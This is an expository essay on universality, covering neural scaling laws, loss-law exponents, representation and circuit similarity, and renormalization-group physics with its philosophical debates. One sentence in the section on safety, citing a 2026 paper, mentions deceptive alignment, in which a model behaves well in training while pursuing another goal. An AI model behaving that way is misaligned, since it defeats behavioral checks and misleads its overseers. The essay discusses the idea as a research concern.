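# Universality classes and architecture-independent behavior in scaled neural networks

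## What is measured when a neural network is scaled

In physics, universality means that some large-scale quantity depends little on the small-scale details of the systems that show it. Certain magnets, at the temperature where they lose their magnetism, follow the same power laws as a fluid at its critical point, although the two have little in common at the atomic scale. Physicists group such systems into one universality class. Researchers compare neural networks to these systems because networks of different design often improve at similar rates as they grow, and sometimes look alike inside. *Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026) argues that weak dependence on microscopic detail suggests that a small number of collective variables govern the large-scale behavior. If so, researchers might be able to understand a large model from a few external measurements, without tracking its billions of internal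 values.

How far that hope is justified depends on which quantity is insensitive to which details. Researchers have used the word "universality" for at least four different findings about networks, each supported by a different kind of evidence.

### Networks, training and loss

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable weights, or parameters, arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using its weights, applies a simple nonlinear operation and passes on a new list. Depth is the number of layers, and width is the length of the lists between them. In a standard transformer (the design behind most language models), depth and width nearly determine the parameter count, which is about 12 × depth × width². A transformer with 48 layers of width 1,600 therefore has roughly 1.5 billion parameters.

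A language model takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and puts out a probability for every possible next token. Its loss is the average, over many tokens, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻², about 14%. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps, each of which lowers the loss on a small batch of text:

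$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here θ stands for all the weights, ∇L for the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η for the learning rate, which sets the step size. A random number, the seed, fixes the initial weights and the order of the data, so two runs of the same program with different seeds end with different weights.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, divide any such system into its architecture, its data, its task and its learning rule. A claim of universality is only definite once it names a quantity and says which of these can change without moving it. Most of the claims concern the architecture, and four kinds matter here:

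- A transformer computes, for each token, a weighted mixture of information from other tokens in the text (the operation known as attention), then processes the result with an ordinary feed-forward layer.
- A recurrent network such as the LSTM reads one token at a time and carries a fixed-size memory forward, with learned gates that set how much of the memory to keep or overwrite.
- A convolutional network slides the same small filters across an image, so that it detects a pattern in the same way wherever the pattern lies.
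- A state-space model such as Mamba also carries a fixed-size state along the text, but updates it by a simple linear rule whose coefficients depend on the current input.

### The law that relates loss to scale

When engineers train the same architecture at many sizes and on many amounts of data, the final losses tend to lie close to a simple formula. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted its now standard version to more than 400 transformers, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters:

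$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large N and D become and should correspond to the unpredictability of text. The second term is the loss added by having only N parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on only D tokens. A and B are coefficients, and α and β are exponents. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so with a fixed compute budget, a larger model means less training data. If N and D are chosen optimally for each budget, the loss above E falls as a power law in compute with exponent αβ/(α+β).

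*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published plot and refitted the formula, obtaining E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. The original fit had β = 0.2849, mainly because the fitting program had stopped too early. This matters when comparing exponents between architectures, because one set of experiments gave a β of 0.28 or 0.37 depending on how carefully the fit was run.

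With the refitted values, a model of 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens has a predicted loss of about 1.97. The floor accounts for 1.82 of that. The two penalties, which are the only parts that further scaling can reduce, account for about 0.08 each.

The logarithm of the size penalty is log A − α log N, so the penalty is a straight line on logarithmic axes, with its height set by the coefficient A and its slope by the exponent α. The table shows the size penalty under the refitted law and for two hypothetical designs. One has half the coefficient, and the other starts with the same penalty as the refitted law at a billion parameters but has an exponent of 0.45.

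| Parameters | Refitted law | Coefficient halved | Exponent 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.357 | 0.179 | 0.357 |
| 10 billion | 0.160 | 0.080 | 0.127 |
| 100 billion | 0.072 | 0.036 | 0.045 |
| 1 trillion | 0.032 | 0.016 | 0.016 |

Halving the coefficient lets a model of any size match an ordinary one 7.3 times as large. The better exponent gives no advantage at a billion parameters, but it is equivalent to a factor of 2 in size at ten billion and 7.6 at a trillion, and the factor keeps growing. Because its effect depends on size, a change of exponent would matter much more to a developer than a change of coefficient, but it is also harder to establish. Over a short range of sizes, a small difference in exponent can look like a difference in coefficient.

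The coefficient is also hard to interpret on its own, because it is the height of the line at N = 1, many orders of magnitude below the size of any real model. The invented design with exponent 0.45 needs a coefficient of about 4,000 to match the other at a billion parameters. Besiroglu and colleagues report a standard error of 1,293 for their estimate of B, compared with 0.02 for β.

Two exponents are also comparable only if the floor was treated in the same way in both fits. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) fitted the loss of transformers with a power law in N that had no floor, and found an exponent of 0.076. Most of the apparent gap between this and 0.35 comes from whether one subtracts the floor, E, before measuring the slope. If the floor is left in the refitted law and the data penalty is set to zero, the slope of the total loss between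 100 million and a billion parameters is 0.080. The near-agreement with 0.076 is partly luck, because the two studies used different text and counted parameters differently.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises treating the law as a local empirical model, since different regimes can have different slopes. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) warn in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* that even the functional form may be an artifact of overly constrained fits.

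### The early reports

The idea that architecture hardly affects the exponent goes back to Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*. They trained networks for translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition on growing portions of a dataset, chose the best model size for each portion, and plotted error against the amount of data. Two kinds of recurrent network for predicting words, an LSTM and a recurrent highway network, had the same exponent, 0.0656, to within 1%. Doubling the LSTM's depth from two layers to four made it about 1.5% worse but didn't change the exponent. Two speech recognizers with different internal designs both had an exponent of 0.299. Hestness and colleagues concluded that better models lower the error without changing how steeply it falls as data grows.

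The exponent did change with the problem, from about 0.07 for words to 0.35 for images. It also changed with how answers were scored. For one set of convolutional image classifiers, the exponent was 0.309 when only the network's top guess counted, and 0.488 when any of its top five guesses could be correct. So the claim that architectures share an exponent only makes sense when the problem and the scoring method are both held fixed.

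Kaplan and colleagues also compared transformers of different shapes with the same parameter count. One with 6 layers of width 4,288 reached a loss within 3% of one with 48 layers of width 1,600. This result is stronger than a shared exponent because it concerns the loss itself, including the coefficient, but it covers only transformers. LSTMs trained by the same team did as well as transformers on tokens near the start of a text but did worse on later ones.

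Neither study compared architectures as different as a transformer and a convolutional network on the same task. Later work has extended the early result and also contradicted it. *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) proposes that generic mechanisms determine the exponents of all current large language models, while *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) reports architectural changes that improve those exponents.

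### Inside the network

Loss is a single number that anyone can compute from a model's outputs. Describing what produces those outputs takes a different vocabulary.

A representation is the list of internal activations a network produces for an input. In a transformer, researchers usually study the residual stream, a running list of numbers for each token that every layer adds to. A feature is a property of the input, such as being in French, that the network encodes, often as a direction in activation space. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. One example, the induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it.

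Features seldom correspond to single neurons. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks encode more features than they have neurons by representing them as overlapping directions in activation space, so one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Partly for this reason, researchers use the word "feature" loosely. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four meanings: a neuron, a direction, a node in a circuit, and an entry in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as sums of a few learned directions. Two networks could easily share features under one definition but not another.

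Individual weights are too fine a level at which to look for agreement between networks. Swapping two neurons in the same feed-forward layer, along with all the weights leading into and out of them, changes the weight matrices but not the function the network computes. Any sensible comparison of internals must therefore be unaffected by such relabelings.

### Four claims under one name

The claim that exponents are shared is about families of models. To test it, researchers train each architecture at several sizes, fit the loss law to its final losses (one point per run), and check whether α and β agree across architectures within their errors.

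The claim that training curves share a shape is about what happens during training. Kaplan and colleagues used "universality of training" to describe their observation that, after an initial transient, one formula fitted the loss curves of all their model sizes, with the same exponent of about 0.76 for the number of training steps. *Universal scaling law* (Bu, Han and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to different architectures and optimizers, and to quantities other than loss. Curves may coincide only after rescaling their axes, which can hide real differences in speed or final performance.

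Two networks' representations agree if their geometry is similar, meaning that inputs close together in one are also close together in the other. To test this, an experimenter feeds the same inputs to both networks. The networks may have different widths and arbitrary axes, so the comparison needs a similarity measure that ignores both, and the result can depend on the measure chosen.

In *Zoom in*, Olah, Goh and colleagues (2020) made the most detailed claim of the four, that similar features and circuits appear across different models. They had image classifiers in mind and offered this as one of three founding claims for a research program. Testing it requires identifying a mechanism in one network, looking for it in another, and showing that it produces the behavior attributed to it in both.

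Evidence for one of these four is weak evidence for the others. An exponent describes how an average changes with size, and two models can have the same average while one is better at French and the other at computer code. Networks can also arrive at similar representations by different methods. For example, a table of stored sums and a procedure for carrying digits can both produce the same encoding of the answer. A common circuit doesn't guarantee a common exponent either, since two architectures may both form induction heads and still gain from added parameters at different rates. There may be deeper reasons why the four go together, but showing this would take an argument or an experiment, not just a shared name.

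Simon and colleagues want a theory of coarse aggregate statistics that would relate to the study of circuits roughly as physics relates to biology, and they expect each to help the other. Aggregate statistics are clearly enough for some purposes. For example, a developer can estimate the loss of a model ten times larger by extrapolating a fitted curve, without examining the network's internals.

Safety questions are often about rare behavior, which barely affects an average. If a change to a model raises its loss by 10 on one token in a million, the average loss rises by only 0.00001. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that changing only the random seed moves the loss by about 0.02, which is two thousand times as much. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that safety measures based on behavior are not robust to failures such as deceptive alignment, in which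 a model behaves well in training while it pursues some other goal. An outside observer can measure much more than loss, and could test for such behavior directly. Universality would have to add a reason to expect that the details nobody examined make no difference to the result. Would any of the four claims, if true, provide one?

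## What a universality class is in physics

Near certain transitions in matter, physicists have a reason to expect that details they haven't examined make no difference. They can work out which microscopic details fade at large scales, which persist, and how fast the influence of each changes. Experimenters observed this insensitivity to detail long before physicists could explain it.

### Fluids and magnets with the same exponent

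A liquid and its vapor can share a sealed container at different densities. Heating brings the two densities together until they become equal at the critical temperature T_c, where liquid and vapor can no longer be distinguished. Similarly, a magnet's magnetization shrinks as the magnet warms and vanishes at a critical temperature. Levelt Sengers, Hocken and Sengers (1977) recount in *Critical-point universality and fluids* that Pierre Curie noticed the resemblance in 1895, when his curves for nickel looked much like the density curves of carbon dioxide.

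Physicists call the vanishing quantity the order parameter. In a magnet it is the magnetization, and in a fluid it is the difference in density between liquid and vapor. If t = 1 − T/T_c is the fractional distance below the critical temperature, then close to that temperature the order parameter m follows a power law:

$$m \approx B\,t^{\beta}$$

B is an amplitude, the counterpart of a coefficient in a scaling law, and β is a critical exponent. (This β is unrelated to the β of the loss law.) For fluids, and for magnets whose atoms can point only up or down, β is about 0.326, so bringing the system ten times closer to T_c cuts the order parameter by a factor of 2.1. Other quantities have their own critical exponents. For example, the correlation length, which is the distance over which one atom's state helps predict another's, grows as t to the power −0.63 in the same systems.

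In 1945 the chemist E. A. Guggenheim published the best-known picture of this regularity. He took several simple fluids and divided each one's temperature and densities by their values at its critical point. Neon's critical temperature is 44 kelvin and xenon's is 290, but on the rescaled axes the data fell on a single curve. The lecture notes *Law of corresponding states* give two formulas for it, where ρ_c is the density at the critical point:

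$$\frac{\rho_{\text{liquid}}-\rho_{\text{vapor}}}{\rho_c} \approx \frac{7}{2}\,t^{1/3}, \qquad \frac{\rho_{\text{liquid}}+\rho_{\text{vapor}}}{2\rho_c} \approx 1+\frac{3}{4}\,t$$

At 1% below the critical temperature, each of these liquids is at about 1.38 times its critical density, and each vapor is at about 0.63 times that density. Kadanoff (2010), in *Theories of Matter*, notes that an exponent of 1/3 fitted the data reasonably well, while the standard theory's value of 1/2 at the time clearly did not. Guggenheim's plot could not have distinguished 1/3 from 0.326, because the two power laws differ by only 1.6% over a tenfold range of t.

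The fluids in Guggenheim's plot share both the exponent and the amplitude of 7/2. They share the amplitude because their molecules attract and repel one another in nearly the same way, apart from differences of size and strength, so their entire curves coincide after rescaling. A magnet shares only the exponent. Universality in the modern sense therefore covers many more systems than the plot did, but fewer of their properties.

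The second formula also shows a difference between fluids and magnets. The average of the liquid and vapor densities rises as the fluid cools, so the two phases are not symmetric, unlike the up and down states of a magnet. Pelissetto and Vicari (2002), in *Critical Phenomena and Renormalization-Group Theory*, explain that this missing symmetry gives fluids extra correction terms. The leading power law is the same in both, and the corrections vanish as t goes to zero.

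Such corrections make an exponent harder to measure, because it is strictly a slope in the limit of small t. For years, fluids did not seem to fit the class that theorists had assigned them to. The progress that Levelt Sengers and colleagues report came partly from optical experiments with a thermostat stable to 20 millionths of a degree.

### An earlier theory with the wrong exponent

The standard model of such a transition is the Ising model. It is a regular lattice with a spin at every site, and each spin is either +1 or −1. Neighboring spins have lower energy when they agree, and heat disturbs the agreement. The probability of an arrangement is proportional to

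$$\exp\Big(K\sum_{\text{neighbors}} s_i s_j + h\sum_i s_i\Big)$$

where K is the strength of the coupling relative to the temperature and h is an outside magnetic field. If +1 stands for a site occupied by a molecule and −1 for an empty one, the same formula describes a crude fluid. Pelissetto and Vicari point out that universality makes this crude model's critical exponents exact for real fluids.

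The first theories of the transition replaced each spin's neighbors by their average, an approximation called mean-field theory. Without an outside field, the average spin m then satisfies m = tanh(m T_c/T). When m is small, tanh x is close to x − x³/3, which gives m² ≈ 3t. The exponent is therefore 1/2 for any lattice in any number of dimensions.

So mean-field theory already predicted a kind of universality. In 1937 Lev Landau generalized it so that only the symmetry of the order parameter mattered. But the exponent it predicted was wrong. Lars Onsager and C. N. Yang later solved the two-dimensional Ising model exactly and found an exponent of 1/8. Mean-field theory averages over the neighbors and so ignores their fluctuations, which near the critical point extend across the whole system and dominate its behavior. Finding that different systems behave alike, as a theory predicts, therefore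 doesn't show that the theory is right about why.

### Coarse-graining, step by step

The theory that replaced it is the renormalization group, which Kenneth Wilson developed around 1970. In his Nobel lecture, Wilson (1982), in *The Renormalization Group and Critical Phenomena*, introduced it as a method for problems that involve many length scales at once. For an Ising model on a square lattice, one round goes as follows:

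1. Divide the lattice into blocks of three by three spins.
2. Replace each block by one new spin, which takes the sign of the majority. A patch of 81 spins becomes a patch of 9.
3. Shrink the picture by a factor of three, so that the new spins are as far apart as the old ones were.
4. Find the couplings between the new spins that reproduce their statistics.

The new couplings define another model of the same general kind, so the round can start again. The last step is the hard one, because the block spins usually interact in ways that the original spins didn't. Distant blocks may influence each other directly, or four blocks may interact jointly. Kadanoff proposed the blocking procedure in the 1960s with only two adjustable quantities, temperature and field. Wilson's version allows every possible kind of coupling. A system is then a point in a space with very many dimensions, and each round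 moves the point.

A simpler form of the procedure is exact for a one-dimensional chain of spins. Averaging over every second spin leaves a chain of the same form with a new coupling K′, where tanh K′ = (tanh K)². If K starts at 1, tanh K starts at 0.76 and falls to 0.58, 0.34, 0.11 and 0.01 in successive rounds. The chain looks more disordered at each larger scale, which is why it has no magnetization at any temperature above absolute zero.

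In two dimensions the outcome depends on the starting temperature. Above the critical temperature, the coupling shrinks toward zero, as it does in the chain. Below it, the coupling grows without limit and the blocks become completely aligned. Exactly at the critical temperature, the couplings settle at finite values that further rounds leave unchanged. Any set of couplings with this property is called a fixed point. Each round divides the correlation length by three, so at a fixed point the correlation length must be zero or infinite. At the critical fixed point it is infinite, so the system has fluctuations of every size and looks statistically the same at every magnification.

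A universality class is the set of all systems that reach the same fixed point in this way. Kadanoff writes in *Theories of Matter* that, at their critical points, the members have the same exponents, the same long-distance correlations and the same singular part of the free energy (the part responsible for the abrupt changes).

### Relevant and irrelevant perturbations

To see which details survive, physicists start at the fixed point and change the system slightly. Near the fixed point, any small change is a combination of special ones that a round of coarse-graining simply multiplies by a constant. If g is the size of such a change and b is the factor by which each round enlarges the scale, then

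$$g' = b^{\,y} g$$

A perturbation with positive y is relevant, which means its effect grows at larger scales. If y is negative, the perturbation is irrelevant and its effect shrinks toward zero. In the rare case where y is zero, the perturbation is marginal.

The three-dimensional Ising class has two relevant perturbations, a departure from the critical temperature (y_t ≈ 1.587) and an external magnetic field (y_h ≈ 2.482). The irrelevant perturbation that fades most slowly has y ≈ −0.83. After ten doublings of the length scale, a departure from the critical temperature has grown about 60,000 times, while this irrelevant perturbation has shrunk to 0.3% of its starting size. An experimenter has to tune the relevant quantities, which for a fluid means setting both temperature and pressure. The irrelevant ones, which include most of the differences between materials, need no tuning.

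The critical exponents follow from the growth rates. With no outside field, the magnetization per spin in d dimensions obeys

$$m(t) = b^{\,y_h-d}\; m(b^{\,y_t}t)$$

Setting b so that b^{y_t} t equals 1 means coarse-graining until the system is no longer close to critical. The last factor is then a constant, and m is proportional to t raised to the power (d − y_h)/y_t. In two dimensions, where y_h = 15/8 and y_t = 1, this exponent is 1/8. In three dimensions it is 0.518/1.587, or 0.326. The growth rates are properties of the fixed point, so every system that reaches it has the same exponents. The amplitude B depends on where the system started, so it usually differs between materials.

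Whether a perturbation is relevant depends on the fixed point, not on the perturbation's size. Even a tiny magnetic field eventually dominates, while a substantial change to the lattice may have no effect at large scales. Above four dimensions, the fluctuations that mean-field theory ignores are irrelevant at its fixed point, and the exponent of 1/2 is correct. In three dimensions they are relevant, and the system flows to a different fixed point. If a perturbation is marginal, as when two Ising models on the same two-dimensional lattice interact, the exponents can change continuously with the strength of the interaction, so no single set of values applies at every strength.

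### The central limit theorem as a small renormalization group

The same method explains why sums of many independent random quantities tend to follow the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution. Jona-Lasinio works through the argument in *Renormalization Group and Probability Theory*. Each round coarse-grains the variables by adding them in pairs, then rescales by dividing each sum by √2.

The shape of a distribution can be described by its cumulants. The first is the mean and the second is the variance. The third measures how lopsided the distribution is and the fourth how heavy its tails are, and for a Gaussian every cumulant after the second is zero. When independent variables are added, their cumulants add too, so pairing doubles the n-th cumulant κₙ. Dividing the variable by √2 then divides it by 2^{n/2}. Each round therefore has the effect

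$$\kappa_n' = 2^{\,1-n/2}\,\kappa_n$$

Each round multiplies the mean by √2, so the mean is relevant. The variance stays the same, so it is marginal. Every higher cumulant shrinks, with the third multiplied by 0.71 and the fourth by 0.5. The table shows these changes for an exponential distribution with mean and variance both equal to 1. Skewness and excess kurtosis are the standardized third and fourth cumulants.

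| Rounds | Variables in each sum | Mean | Skewness | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 6 | 64 | 8 | 0.25 | 0.094 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 32 | 0.0625 | 0.006 |

After ten rounds, someone who sees only the sums, with the mean subtracted, would struggle to tell whether they came from an exponential distribution or from, say, rolls of a die.

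The result requires finite variance. *Generalized Central Limit Theorem and Renormalization Group* (Calvo, Cuchí and colleagues, 2010) studies the same procedure with other divisors. If the probability density falls off as 1/|x|^{1+μ}, with μ between 0 and 2, extreme values are common enough to make the variance infinite. The right divisor is then 2^{1/μ}, and the sums approach a different family of limits, the Lévy stable distributions. The Cauchy distribution is the case μ = 1. The average of two Cauchy variables has the same distribution as one of them, so averaging a million readings is no better than taking one. The divisor has to match the tails, because dividing Cauchy sums by √2 makes their spread increase in every round, while dividing finite-variance sums by 2 makes them collapse onto their mean.

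The central limit theorem also depends on independence. Jona-Lasinio describes a critical point as a place where the theorem fails because the spins are too strongly correlated for √2 to be the right divisor. At high temperature, the total of a million Ising spins has a typical size of order a thousand, the square root of their number. At the critical point in two dimensions, the typical size grows as the number of spins to the power 15/16, so for a million spins it is of order 400,000.

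A system's universality class can also depend on which quantity is measured. Amir (2019), in *An elementary renormalization-group approach to the Generalized Central Limit Theorem*, applies nearly the same procedure to the largest of many independent variables instead of their sum, and recovers three classes of limit, named after Gumbel, Weibull and Fréchet. A uniform distribution, an exponential one, and one whose density falls off as 1/x⁴ all have finite variance, so sums of independent draws from each approach a Gaussian. But the maximum falls in the Weibull class for the uniform distribution, the Gumbel class for the exponential and the Fréchet class for the power law. Knowing that the sums agree therefore reveals very little about rare, extreme events.

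### What determines the class, and what the class leaves open

The universality class of an ordinary critical point depends only on the number of spatial dimensions, the symmetry of the order parameter, and the range of the interactions. Symmetry here mostly means how many independent directions the order parameter can point in. The range matters because a particle that interacts directly with very many others responds to something close to their average, so mean-field theory works well.

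| Class | What defines it | β | Correlation-length exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-field | Long-range forces, or more than four dimensions | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Ising, two dimensions | Up or down only, short range | 1/8 | 1 |
| Ising, three dimensions | Up or down only, short range | 0.326 | 0.630 |
| XY, three dimensions | Any direction in a plane, short range | 0.349 | 0.672 |
| Heisenberg, three dimensions | Any direction in space, short range | 0.369 | 0.711 |

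Superfluid helium belongs to the XY class along with certain magnets, although helium is a liquid and the magnets are solids. Nickel, which Curie compared with carbon dioxide, is closer to the Heisenberg class, so the resemblance he saw was approximate. In three dimensions, the critical exponents of these classes are close to one another. Over a tenfold range of t, the Ising and XY predictions for the order parameter differ by about 5%, so without the theory an experimenter could easily have put both kinds of system in one class.

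Even when two systems certainly belong to the same class, a good deal can differ between them:

- Their critical temperatures are unrelated. Measured in units of the coupling energy, the two-dimensional Ising model's is 1.52 on a honeycomb lattice, 2.27 on a square one and 3.64 on a triangular one, and β is 1/8 on all three.
- Most amplitudes differ, although certain ratios of amplitudes are universal.
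- Far from the critical point the irrelevant perturbations have not had room to fade, and each material has its own behavior. The class says nothing about a liquid's freezing point or a magnet's hardness.
- The corrections to the leading power law can have different sizes, and some may be present in one system and absent from another.
- Rates of change in time may differ. Systems with identical equilibrium exponents can relax toward equilibrium with different exponents, so physicists divide the equilibrium classes into smaller dynamical ones.

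Physicists can't recover a system's microscopic details from its large-scale behavior, because coarse-graining discards information and many different starting points lead to the same fixed point. In *Theories of Matter*, Kadanoff concludes that it is nearly impossible to reconstruct the small-scale interactions from large-scale data. A physicist who measures β = 0.326 can infer the universality class but not whether the sample is a fluid or a magnet.

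### Conditions for a claim of universality

The physical argument depends on four things, and a claim about any other kind of system needs a counterpart for each of them.

"Large-scale" has a meaning only if a scale is defined. In a magnet the scale is distance, and in the central limit theorem it is the number of variables in each sum. A neural network has several possible scales, including its width, parameter count and dataset size, and details that stop mattering as one of these grows may still matter as another grows.

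There also has to be a coarse-graining, an explicit rule that turns a detailed description into one with fewer variables and can be applied again to the result. Without such a rule, "relevant" and "irrelevant" are only labels for what turned out to matter and what didn't. Measuring ever larger systems can't replace the rule, because it shows the trend in some quantity but not what happened to the details. Whether networks have a suitable rule is a question for the theory of idealized networks.

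The claim must also name a limit. Kadanoff (2009), in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, explains that a finite system has no sharp phase transition, because a finite sum of smooth exponentials is itself smooth. In 1937, attendees at a meeting in honor of van der Waals disagreed about whether statistical mechanics could account for a sharp transition, and the chairman put the question to a vote. Philosophers still argue about how an infinite idealization can explain a finite object. For practical purposes, the rate of approach to the limit matters, because a limit with no known rate gives no assurance about a system of any particular size. The central limit theorem, for example, is useful for a sum of 1,024 exponential variables because the remaining skewness is known to be 0.0625.

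Finally, there must be a way to assign a system to a class before measuring its exponents. A physicist can predict a magnet's β from its dimension, symmetry and range of interaction, and a measurement can prove the prediction wrong. Kadanoff observes in *Theories of Matter* that people now speak of a universality class whenever two systems show some unexpected or deep identity of behavior. That usage becomes circular if researchers sort systems into classes by their measured exponents, because the members of each class then share an exponent by construction, and the classification can't predict the exponent of an unmeasured system.

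## When details can be left out of an explanation

The renormalization group shows why carbon dioxide and some magnets share a critical exponent, but philosophers of science disagree about what follows. Hardly anyone disputes that the details do not affect the exponent, β, which is still 0.326 if carbon dioxide is replaced with xenon. A stronger claim is that nobody needs to know the details to explain the exponent, and a still stronger one is that nobody needs to study the details at all. The physics directly supports only the first claim, and the other two need separate arguments.

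### One property, many realizations

A property is multiply realizable if systems with different physical arrangements can have it. In the 1960s and 1970s, Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor used this idea to argue against reductionism, the thesis that a lower-level science such as physics can in principle explain whatever a higher-level science explains. They had psychology in mind, but Putnam's best-known example is a peg. A cube 15/16 of an inch wide passes through a square hole one inch wide but not through a round hole one inch across. Putnam thought that the shapes explain this, and that a list of the peg's molecules would be a terrible explanation or none at all, because a peg of the same shape made of other molecules would behave the same way.

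Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, sets out the argument as three premises:

1. Higher-level sciences describe multiply realizable properties, and these give good explanations.
2. If a property is multiply realizable, a lower-level science explains its effects badly or not at all.
3. If so, reductionism is false.

Sober rejects the second premise because an explanation with more detail than someone wanted is still an explanation. The peg's color is irrelevant because it plays no part in causing the outcome, but the molecules do play a part. Sober sees no objective rule for preferring a general explanation, which covers more cases, to a detailed one, which explains each case more fully.

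The details can also improve a prediction. Suppose that a property P always takes one of two forms, A₁ or A₂, and that P makes an outcome Q more likely. Then

$$\Pr(Q\mid P)=\Pr(Q\mid A_1)\Pr(A_1\mid P)+\Pr(Q\mid A_2)\Pr(A_2\mid P)$$

so the general law gives only an average. Sober's example is smoking, where different cigarettes might contain different carcinogens. If half of smokers inhaled an ingredient that gave them a 30% risk of cancer and half inhaled one that gave them a 10% risk, the law for smokers would say 20%, which is wrong for every one of them. Critical exponents are unusual because all the realizations agree, so averaging loses nothing. The same fluids have very different critical temperatures, and an average of those would be nearly useless for any particular fluid.

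Fodor's version of the argument concerned laws instead of single events. In principle, a physicist could derive the exponent from the molecules of carbon dioxide, then from those of xenon, and so on through every fluid, and join the results with "or". Fodor denied that this would explain the general law, because he thought a genuine law can't be a disjunction. Sober replies that this would remove much of the mystery, and that it is unclear what makes a law disjunctive, since the law that water boils above 100°C could also be written as a long list of temperatures. This seems right as a reply to Fodor, but it doesn't help much with universality, because a list of separate derivations that all end in 0.326 would leave their agreement looking like a coincidence.

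### Batterman's argument and Franklin's reply

Robert Batterman tried to explain that agreement in "Multiple Realizability and Universality" (2000). Fodor had found it mysterious that so many complicated microscopic events settle into stable large-scale regularities. Batterman's answer was that most of the microscopic differences don't matter, and that the renormalization group shows which ones do. With a premise about infinity that he added in later work, the argument runs:

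1. Why this fluid has an exponent of 0.326 and why so many different systems have it are separate questions.
2. Deriving the exponent for each system in turn answers only the question about individual systems.
3. The renormalization group answers the question about the pattern, by showing that the dimension and the symmetry matter and that most other differences don't.
4. It does so by means of a fixed point with an infinite correlation length, which no finite sample has.
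5. The explanation therefore can't be derived from the parts of any real sample.

*Universality and RG Explanations* (Batterman, 2017) supports the second premise by quoting the physicist Michael Fisher. Fisher wrote that even if a large enough computer solved the quantum equations for a material and produced the right exponent, physicists would still not understand why the exponent depends only on dimension and symmetry.

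Batterman defines the pattern itself as a kind of stability, following Kadanoff. Imagine a dial λ that gradually changes one magnet into another, for example by strengthening the coupling between spins that are not immediate neighbors. If ε is the distance from the critical temperature, h is the outside field and m₀ is the magnetization at λ = 0, universality means that

$$M(\varepsilon,h,\lambda)=a\,m_0(c\,\varepsilon,\;b\,h)$$

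where a, b and c depend on λ. Turning the dial moves the critical temperature and stretches the axes, but the function keeps its form. With no field, m₀ is proportional to ε^β, so M is proportional to a·c^β·ε^β, and only the amplitude has changed. Some dials do change the form. One that gradually frees the spins to point in any direction, instead of only up or down, takes the magnet into a different class. Explaining universality therefore means explaining why the behavior survives some changes and not others.

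Franklin (2019), in *Universality Reduced*, agrees that the renormalization group gives the best explanation of universality, and he doesn't want to replace it with a microscopic account. But he denies that the explanation is irreducible. He counts an explanation as reducible if lower-level facts account for each dependency it cites and justify leaving out whatever it omits. The renormalization group can discard details because a system at its critical point is scale invariant (it looks the same at every magnification), so Franklin tries to explain scale invariance from the behavior of molecules.

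Below a fluid's critical temperature, turning liquid into vapor takes energy, called latent heat, because molecules have to break away from one another. At the critical point, the latent heat falls to zero and the compressibility, which measures how much the volume responds to pressure, becomes infinite. Nothing then stops a bubble from growing, so the fluid contains bubbles of all sizes. They scatter light, which turns some clear liquids milky. Infinite compressibility alone does not make a fluid scale invariant, since it also occurs in ordinary boiling, where the latent heat is not zero and the fluid is not scale invariant.

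Magnets reach the same condition through a different mechanism. At low temperatures, a patch of flipped spins raises the energy and tends to flip back, while at the critical temperature patches can grow as large as the sample. Once the fluctuations span regions with enormous numbers of particles, properties tied to a particular scale lose their influence. Franklin doesn't require the same mechanism in every member of a class, as long as the differences end up irrelevant in each.

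Franklin treats the infinite correlation length as an approximation that makes the mathematics manageable. A real sample is scale invariant only over a range of lengths, but that range is enough for the explanation. *Explaining universality* also argues that the key to the explanation need not involve infinite systems, even though the method refers to them. Batterman's account allows for this, since he says that a real sample near its critical point starts close to an idealized one and that the flow near the fixed point explains its behavior.

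Franklin admits that his account of scale invariance is qualitative, and he assumes without argument that the shared dimension and symmetry are reducible. Batterman also objected to Franklin's earlier work that the field-theoretic version of the renormalization group, on which Franklin relies, assumes part of what needs explaining. It starts from a formula that already omits most microscopic details and has the symmetry built in. Even so, Franklin gives a good reason to reject Batterman's final step. An explanation can be about a whole class and still depend on the interactions inside each member, because those interactions make each sample scale invariant.

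### Minimal models

The Ising model contains no molecules, yet it gives carbon dioxide's critical exponent. In "Minimal Model Explanations" (2014), Batterman and Collin Rice ask how such a crude model can explain anything about a real fluid. They define a minimal model, in the physicist Nigel Goldenfeld's words, as the one that "most economically caricatures the essential physics". Their main example is a lattice gas, in which particles move around a hexagonal grid according to simple rules. Averaging over many grid points gives a density and a momentum, and the momentum has the same parabolic profile across a pipe as in a real fluid flowing smoothly.

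The usual view is that a model explains because it accurately represents certain features of its target. Batterman and Rice call this a common features account, and argue against it:

1. The lattice gas and a real fluid share locality, conservation laws and symmetry, but the model misrepresents nearly everything else.
2. Listing the shared features doesn't say why the behavior requires them, why the other details make no difference, or why such different systems have these features in common.
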